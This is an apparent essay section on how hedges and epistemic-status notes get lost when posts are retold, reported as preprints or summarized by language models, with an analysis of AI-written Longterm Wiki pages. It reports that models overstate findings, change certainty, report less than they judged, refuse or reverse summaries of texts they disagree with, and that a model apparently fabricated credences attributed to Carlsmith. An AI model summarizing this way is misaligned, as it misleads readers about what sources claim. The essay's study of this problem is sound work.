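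Marsh (2007), in *Retelling is not the same as recalling*, notes that people taking a memory test try to be complete and accurate, while people telling a story adapt it to their audience and purpose. Marsh adds that retelling affects later memory, partly because people rehearse what they choose to tell. Someone who describes a post to three colleagues without mentioning its note has rehearsed the claim three times but not the note, which may make the note harder to remember.

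The 2012 result is about whole details disappearing, whereas in most of the losses in alignment writing the claim survives without its marker. But if unhedged details are the ones people pass on, removing the hedges from the sentences below an opening note, as gwern's style guide recommends, makes people more likely to repeat those sentences. That is an inference from speech to writing, and Liu and Fox Tree didn't test notes. Sharkey's experience with the estimate of 100,000 features also shows that a hedged number can spread anyway if it is striking enough.

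People can also remember a claim but forget its marker. Summarizing earlier work, Mayo, Schul and Rosenthal (2014) write that people who read "not X" tend to forget the "not" and remember X. Forgetting a credence below 50%, such as the 30% in the invented post about safety research, has much the same effect. Mayo and colleagues were investigating an opposite effect, in which denying a detail can suppress memory of the thing it belongs to, so people don't always remember the claim after reading a denial.

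Whether readers remember a warning may also depend on their language. Turkish speakers describing a past event must choose a verb ending that shows whether they witnessed it. *Does source reliability moderate the survival processing effect* describes research in which Turkish speakers remembered firsthand information, and its source, better than secondhand information. English speakers who read words such as "reportedly" or "presumably" showed no such difference. The two groups differed in more than grammar, so grammar may not explain the result. Still, it is a reason not to expect much from an optional adverb, which English readers may treat as unimportant.

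Economists ran the most direct test of retelling in online experiments with more than 5,000 participants. Some listened to a one-minute forecast, such as how fast home prices would grow in an American city, and earned money for recording a faithful version of it. Others then heard either the original or a retelling and stated their own beliefs. The retellings lost more information about the forecast's reliability than about its prediction. Listeners who hear a prediction without learning how reliable it is will treat strong and weak forecasts much alike.

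These participants had just heard the message and had an incentive to repeat it accurately, so carelessness and forgetting over time can't explain the whole loss. Academic writers work from a written text, and a credence such as 5% is easier to copy than a speaker's tone or a vague qualification. The experiments are therefore probably a better guide to podcasts and conversations than to academic citations.

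### Readers who doubt too much

Readers who notice a marker don't always give it the right weight. *How authority affects social evaluations of negotiation words* reports that hedges lowered people's ratings of how knowledgeable a speaker was, whatever the speaker's level of authority, while emphatic words didn't raise the ratings. Hedging can therefore make an author seem less knowledgeable, and adding emphatic words won't necessarily make up for it. The experiment measured impressions of the speaker, so it doesn't show that anyone believed the hedged statements less.

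In British surveys of about 1,000 people each, a verbal reminder that a figure was uncertain made people trust the source less and apparently led them to overestimate the uncertainty. This favors a credence or a range over a phrase such as "very rough". Forum readers might react less strongly because they are more used to rough estimates than the general public.

MichaelA raised a related worry about the custom of presenting the best arguments against one's own view. He cited an experiment in which 320 undergraduates read different articles about vaccines and autism. Those who read an article presenting both sides became less sure that vaccines are safe and were less likely to plan to vaccinate their future children. He said that applying this result to forum norms was speculative, and noted that experts disagree far more on most of the forum's topics than they do on vaccines. Still, when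 a writer lists a weak objection out of politeness, readers may think experts are more divided than they are.

### "Not peer reviewed"

A preprint is a scientific paper released before peer review. The medical preprint server medRxiv warns that its papers are preliminary, that doctors shouldn't rely on them, and that news media shouldn't report them as established. Like Cotra's request in 2020, the warning covers how people share the work. It is also the closest equivalent to an epistemic status that more than a few researchers have looked for in news coverage.

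Alice Fleerackers and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating Scientific Uncertainty in an Age of COVID-19*, examined online news stories about COVID-19 preprints from the early months of the pandemic, from outlets that included medical news sites, traditional newspapers and aggregators. About half of the stories indicated some uncertainty, for example by calling the study a preprint, unreviewed, preliminary or in need of verification. Outlets rarely did so consistently, and they were much more likely to call the work simply "research" than a preprint.

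Any one of these signs was enough for a story to count, so at most about half of the stories told readers the work was unreviewed. Reporters covering preprints also had an easier job than reporters covering forum posts. A preprint's notice is short and the same for every paper, while an epistemic status may need a paragraph to explain, and its author may be joking. On the other hand, early 2020 was an unusual time, when editors wanted results quickly. The figure also covers only journalism, so it doesn't show how often academic papers pass on a preprint's status or a forum post's note.

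Even a notice that reaches readers may not affect them. Tobias Wingen, Jana Berkessel and Simone Dohle (2022), in *Caution, Preprint!*, ran five studies with non-scientists in Germany and the United States. Without an explanation, participants found results from preprints as credible as results from peer-reviewed articles. They rated the preprints lower once the researchers explained what peer review is and that preprints haven't been through it. A shortened explanation also worked, and the researchers recommended adding it to preprints.

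Their finding supports Said Achmiz's argument in the 2018 LessWrong thread that readers need shared background to understand labels. "Epistemic status: exploratory" is probably no clearer to a newspaper reader than "preprint" was to Wingen's participants, so a reporter who copies the label faithfully may still convey nothing. Readers would understand "The author wrote this in an afternoon and thinks it is probably wrong" without an explanation. The studies show that an explained label can work, but they measured credibility soon after reading, so they don't show how long the effect lasts.

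### When a post outgrows its note

A commenter in the EA Forum thread also argued that dropping a note can be reasonable. If a post with a cautious note becomes popular, attracts a lot of scrutiny and survives it, its "de facto" epistemic status may be higher than the one stated at the top. The commenter made an exception for cases where everyone who scrutinized the post was unfamiliar with literature that contradicts it.

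How much surviving criticism should raise confidence in a post depends on how good its critics are. Suppose an author gives a claim a 30% chance of being true, and careful experts would refute it 80% of the time if it were false and wrongly reject it 10% of the time if it were true. The chance that the claim is true and survives is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, and the chance that it is false and survives is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, so a claim that survives has a 0.27/0.41, or about 66%, chance of being true. If casual readers would catch a false claim only 20% of the time and wrongly reject a true one 5% of the time, that chance is 0.285/0.845, or about 34%. Upvotes from casual readers are therefore almost no evidence for the claim, however many there are, unless additional readers catch different errors.

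One claim in a post can also turn out better supported than the post's epistemic-status note suggested, and another less so, as happened with the 2022 interim report on sparse autoencoders.

Readers who see only the confident version can't tell whether the person citing it knew about the scrutiny or never saw the note. A citation can avoid this by adding a clause that names the later evidence, for example "Sharkey and colleagues proposed the method in an interim report, and others have since replicated the result on artificial data".

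The thread also contained a proposal to hire a reviewer to check posts that nobody qualified has checked against the existing literature. The reviewer would focus on popular posts that have cautious notes and seem likely to affect decisions. The verdict would give people who cite a post a better guide than the author's first guess or the number of upvotes. LessWrong's annual review does some of this, but it depends on volunteers and often on the original author, as it did for Charbel-Raphaël's post.

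## AI-written summaries of hedged text

Someone who reads only a summary of a post won't see any warning the summary leaves out. Large language models now write many of these summaries, and researchers have tested how faithfully the models summarize scientific and medical texts.

### Peters and Chin-Yee's experiment

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 AI-written summaries with the original texts. The summaries came from ten models, including several versions of ChatGPT and Claude. Of these summaries, 4,300 covered abstracts from leading science and medical journals, and 600 covered full medical articles.

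The study measured whether a summary made a finding sound broader than the original did. Coders called a conclusion "generalized" if it described a whole category without a quantity ("parental warmth is protective"), reported a result in the present tense, or recommended an action. One clinical trial found that two weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3's summary called dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" for them.

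Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already had a generalized conclusion. The table shows how many more of the 100 summaries had one, for each model and request.

| Model | Plain request | Request to work step by step | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 45 | 55 | 60 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 69 | 56 | 73 |
| DeepSeek | 26 | 48 | 67 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 19 | 4 |

The paper's headline range of 26–73% covers the first three models. This range is the increase over the originals, so the share of summaries with generalized conclusions was higher, reaching 93% for LLaMA 3.3.

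Asking for accuracy made most models' summaries worse, and across the models given this request it roughly doubled the odds of a generalized conclusion (odds ratio 1.90, 95% interval 1.11 to 3.26). Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracies may have made inaccuracies more likely, much as telling people not to think of a pink elephant makes them think of one, but they didn't test this. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better when asked for accuracy, and the Claude models' summaries were generally closest to the originals.

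The comparison with human writers used NEJM Journal Watch, in which medical experts summarize new research for other experts. The odds of a generalized conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the machine summaries (95% interval 3.06 to 7.70). The abstract's phrase "nearly five times more likely" can mislead, because 4.85 is a ratio of odds, not probabilities. If 20% of the human summaries had generalized conclusions, the odds would be one to four, and multiplying them by 4.85 gives a probability of about 55%, less than three times as high. The comparison covers only GPT-4 and GPT-4o models and DeepSeek, and press officers might generalize more than these experts did.

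The experiment tested whether summaries drew overly broad conclusions, which is different from whether they dropped hedges. Many summaries kept "may" and still counted as generalized. A summary could also omit "very weak, tentative evidence" and pass if it used the past tense and referred to a specific sample. The experiment is therefore good evidence that these models overstated research findings, but only indirect evidence about whether they preserved confidence markers.

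### Newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on models from late 2025 or 2026. The closest later test measures confidence directly. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models single sentences reporting scientific findings and asked them to paraphrase each one or rewrite it for The New York Times. GPT-5.4 mini then judged whether the original or the new version sounded more certain, without being told which was which. Its judgments tracked the average of 129 human annotators better than a typical annotator's did, though the annotators often disagreed with one another.

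Belem and colleagues also tested the companies' larger models on the newspaper task. The last column below is the difference between the previous two.

| Model | Certainty changed | Certainty raised | Certainty lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 50% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67% | 40% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 32% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 70% | 50% | 20% |
| GPT-5.4 | 46% | 15% | 31% |

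Larger Claude models distorted certainty less, but even Opus 4.7 changed it in more than half of the sentences. Claude did well in the 2025 experiment but not on this task. Some of the distortion comes from the newspaper style, since the same judge found changed certainty in 24% of real news versions by human writers. The comparison is rough because those writers weren't following the same instructions.

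The results for hedged sentences are the most relevant to forum posts. When the original finding sounded uncertain, four of the five models in the main test made it sound more certain in 50–75% of cases.

The same team had five models summarize 500 academic abstracts. Of the claims they kept, the models made 11% to 23% sound more certain than in the original, and they raised certainty 3 to 11 times as often as they lowered it. GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7 weren't in this test, and the researchers checked its scoring against human judgments less thoroughly.

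*Possible or Definite?* (Du, Lu and Qu, 2026) found larger losses when three 2025 models summarized clinical notes for the next doctor. The models mentioned only 50–55% of the conditions the researchers had marked in the notes. When they mentioned a condition, they kept its level of certainty less than half the time and changed it to definite about 40% of the time. These rates include unhedged statements, since more than a third of the marked items were firm denials such as "no pneumonia".

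One of the models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, could identify levels of certainty that it failed to preserve in its summaries. When asked directly how certain a phrase was, it chose the correct level out of five 78% of the time.

GPT-6 Astra, which is newer than any model in these tests, shows a similar gap between judging and reporting. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) tested models on questions from papers published after the models' training. Astra correctly judged 98% of the questions to be unstudied, but its answers stated this clearly 90 percentage points less often. Across 22 models, the more capable ones judged more accurately and had larger reporting gaps. The models were answering questions instead of summarizing, so the results don't show how Astra would treat an epistemic status, but they do make it risky to assume that better models will report uncertainty better.

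Together, these experiments show that 2026 models still change how certain a text sounds. They don't show whether the 2025 problem has shrunk, because they use different tasks and measures.

### Hedges the source didn't have

The last row of the table above shows the opposite error. GPT-5.4 made findings less certain about twice as often as it made them more certain. Du and colleagues found much less of this error. Their models added caution to only about 2% of the conditions that the summaries mentioned.

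A summary can weaken a claim and still be faithful to its source. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* that a qualification can correct an overstatement, preserve a real limitation, or introduce a doubt that the source never raised. Readers have to check the source to tell which. For example, a summary of Charbel-Raphaël's interpretability post that added "the author may be overstating this" would have accurately reported his opening note.

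Models may also add doubt when they disagree with a text. For *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) wrote 940 pairs of documents that differed only in whether the main claim fitted what models believe. Claude Sonnet 4.6 faithfully summarized only 67% of the documents that contradicted its beliefs. Failures across models included changing "confirmed" to "claims", inserting words such as "falsely", refusing to summarize, and reversing the claim without saying so.

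On political, moral and unsettled scientific questions, every model was faithful at least 87% of the time when simply asked for a summary. Forecasts about AI probably belong in this group, so disagreement may seldom lead a model to hedge them in a summary. But when the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to reason before summarizing, its faithfulness rate on these questions fell to 31%, partly because it often treated sources as fictional or hypothetical.

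Summaries can also change how a text hedges. In *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026), summaries of Japanese medical videos lost conversational hedges, while formal expressions of uncertainty became relatively more prominent. Forum posts often hedge conversationally, so their "kinda" and "I guess" may be less likely to survive summarization than "preliminary evidence suggests". Nobody appears to have tested this on English forum posts.

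### Two pages of the Longterm Wiki

The Longterm Wiki, a reference website about AI risk, publishes AI-written descriptions of alignment texts. These are useful examples because readers can compare them with the originals.

Its page on Christiano's "My views on 'doom'" calls the post "a useful baseline for comparing risk assessments across the field". That is an odd recommendation for numbers that Christiano says have half a significant figure. It doesn't flatly contradict his advice against deferring to his estimates, since a number can be used as a baseline without being believed, but the page mentions neither warning.

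The two-sentence summary elsewhere on the same page is better. It gives a 22% probability of AI takeover, distinguishes extinction from losing control of the future, and describes the estimates as rough, personal and subject to significant uncertainty. Most human-made lists of P(doom) kept less of this information.

The list of key points below the summary has two errors. The first is attributing 7 of the 22 percentage points to "other sources", when Christiano meant AI systems built by earlier AI systems. The second is the statement that his estimates "fluctuate as new considerations arise", when by his own account they usually changed without any new evidence. The second error makes the changes sound like careful updating and the estimates look more reliable than he claimed.

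The page also gives the post a credibility rating of 3 out of 5, "Good", based on its publication on LessWrong. Under that rule, a LessWrong post written as a joke would get the same rating as one reporting a year's research, whatever their authors wrote at the top. Readers may mistake the rating for a judgment of the post itself.

The wiki's preview of the original text loses information in a simpler way, by copying only the start of the post. It stops partway through Christiano's caveats, after he calls the numbers best guesses but before he gives any of the eight probabilities. Whatever program wrote the summary above it must have had access to more than the preview, because the summary includes several of those probabilities.

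The one-line description of Longterm Wiki's *Carlsmith's Six-Premise Argument* preserves the date, the update and the "greater than" sign: "Originally estimated ~5% risk by 2070, updated to >10%." In the comparison of eight texts about Carlsmith's report, only one kept both figures and the date. The wiki's line omits his warning that the estimate was highly unstable, which would have taken two more words.

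Further down the page is a table with a column headed "Carlsmith (2023 Update)", which gives a revised credence for each premise.

| Premise | Carlsmith's report | Wiki's "2023 Update" |
|---|---|---|
| APS systems are possible by 2070 | 65% | ≈75% |
| Strong incentives to build them | 80% | ≈80% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build | 40% | ≈45% |
| Damaging power-seeking | 65% | ≈70% |
| Humanity loses power permanently | 40% | ≈45% |
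| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | ≈95% |
| Product of the six | 5.1% | 8.1% |
| Total given by the wiki | ≈5% | >10% |

Carlsmith's report doesn't contain the revised credences. His update, made in May 2022 rather than 2023, changed only the total. The wiki cites three sources for its whole table without showing which figure comes from which. Carlsmith wrote only one of them in 2023, an October post about how superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, had judged his premises. Unless that post contains the revised credences, they have no visible source.

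A language model seems to have made up the revised credences to fit a higher total. The six credences multiply to about 8%, below the ">10%" printed under them. Carlsmith's allowance for scenarios outside the six premises could close that gap, but the page doesn't mention it there. Another table, headed "Carlsmith's Own Updates", lists better alignment techniques as a reason to lower the third premise, but the revised credence for that premise rises from 40% to 45%. Attributing these credences to Carlsmith is justified only if they appear in his own writing.

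The page also changes what he was estimating. It keeps his 65% for the first premise but defines APS systems as outperforming humans "at most cognitive tasks", where he required only some tasks that bring power. Its summary table gives the question as whether "we" will develop such systems, but his 65% was the probability that building them would be possible and affordable. In his fourth premise, the wiki replaces the threshold of more than a trillion dollars of damage with "significantly harm humans". These changes are hard to notice because the percentages are correct.

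The "2023 Update" column is a worse problem than a missing hedge. A reader can find a claim's missing epistemic status by opening the post, but may search everything Carlsmith has written without finding these credences. Precise figures in a table labeled with his name are also much easier to cite than a vague remark that he had become more worried.

### Why a summary may omit the opening note

An opening epistemic-status note usually isn't attached to any one claim, so when a summary has room for only three of a post's ten claims, the note may not even be a candidate for inclusion. Asking for "the main points" makes this worse, because an epistemic status isn't obviously a point.

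This explanation is plausible but untested. None of these experiments used epistemic-status notes. Belem and colleagues' method for whole documents would probably not detect that a summary had dropped one, because it pairs each claim in the source with the matching claim in the summary and compares how certain the two sound. If a post gives a prediction 30% in a note and then states it without hedging, a summary that repeats the unhedged prediction would look faithful.

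Appearing at the start of a post could also help an epistemic-status note survive summarization. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) reports that, in some fields, a model rated a paper's main result as stronger when it read the abstract than when it read the discussion section. The study covered one model and a small set of journals. Academic papers tend to put caveats late, so a program that reads only the beginning may miss them, but on LessWrong it would see the note first, as readers of link previews do.

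Researchers have tested several explanations for why models distort hedges within sentences. Belem and colleagues found that shorter outputs didn't fully explain the increase in certainty, and that a model's agreement with a claim was almost unrelated to how it changed the claim's certainty. They suggest that models may have learned the confident style of science journalism, or that training on human preferences rewards decisive answers, but both explanations are still conjectures.

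Instructions help somewhat. Telling models to preserve meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the original certainty reduced distortion in newspaper rewriting from 64% to 42% of sentences. The remaining errors no longer favored confidence, but raised and lowered certainty about equally often. Du and colleagues got a similar improvement by telling models not to turn hedged statements into definite ones, though their best result for summaries was still only 63% with the right level of certainty. Both sets of instructions specifically addressed certainty, unlike the general request for accuracy that backfired in 2025.

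Evidence conflicts on the best temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's wording is. Peters and Chin-Yee recommended a temperature of zero because it reduced broad conclusions. Belem and colleagues found that choosing the most likely word every time, as a model does at temperature zero, increased distortion of certainty by 9–20%. A temperature of zero may therefore make a summary less likely to broaden a finding but also make the finding sound more certain.

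Summarizing a summary can make claims sound even more certain. When Claude Haiku 4.5 repeatedly paraphrased sentences from radiology reports, the share that sounded more certain than the original rose from 20% after one round to 40% after five. With scientific findings, most of the change happened in the first round. A wiki biography based on a summary of a forum post could therefore lose more of the post's hedging than the summary did, though a program that returned to the post each time would avoid this.

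A simple experiment could test opening notes directly. Researchers could take posts with an epistemic status, move that information into the sentences that make the claims, and have several models summarize both versions. Readers who saw only the summaries would then estimate how confident the author was. If the versions with inline markers produced better estimates, authors would have evidence for putting their credences beside their claims.
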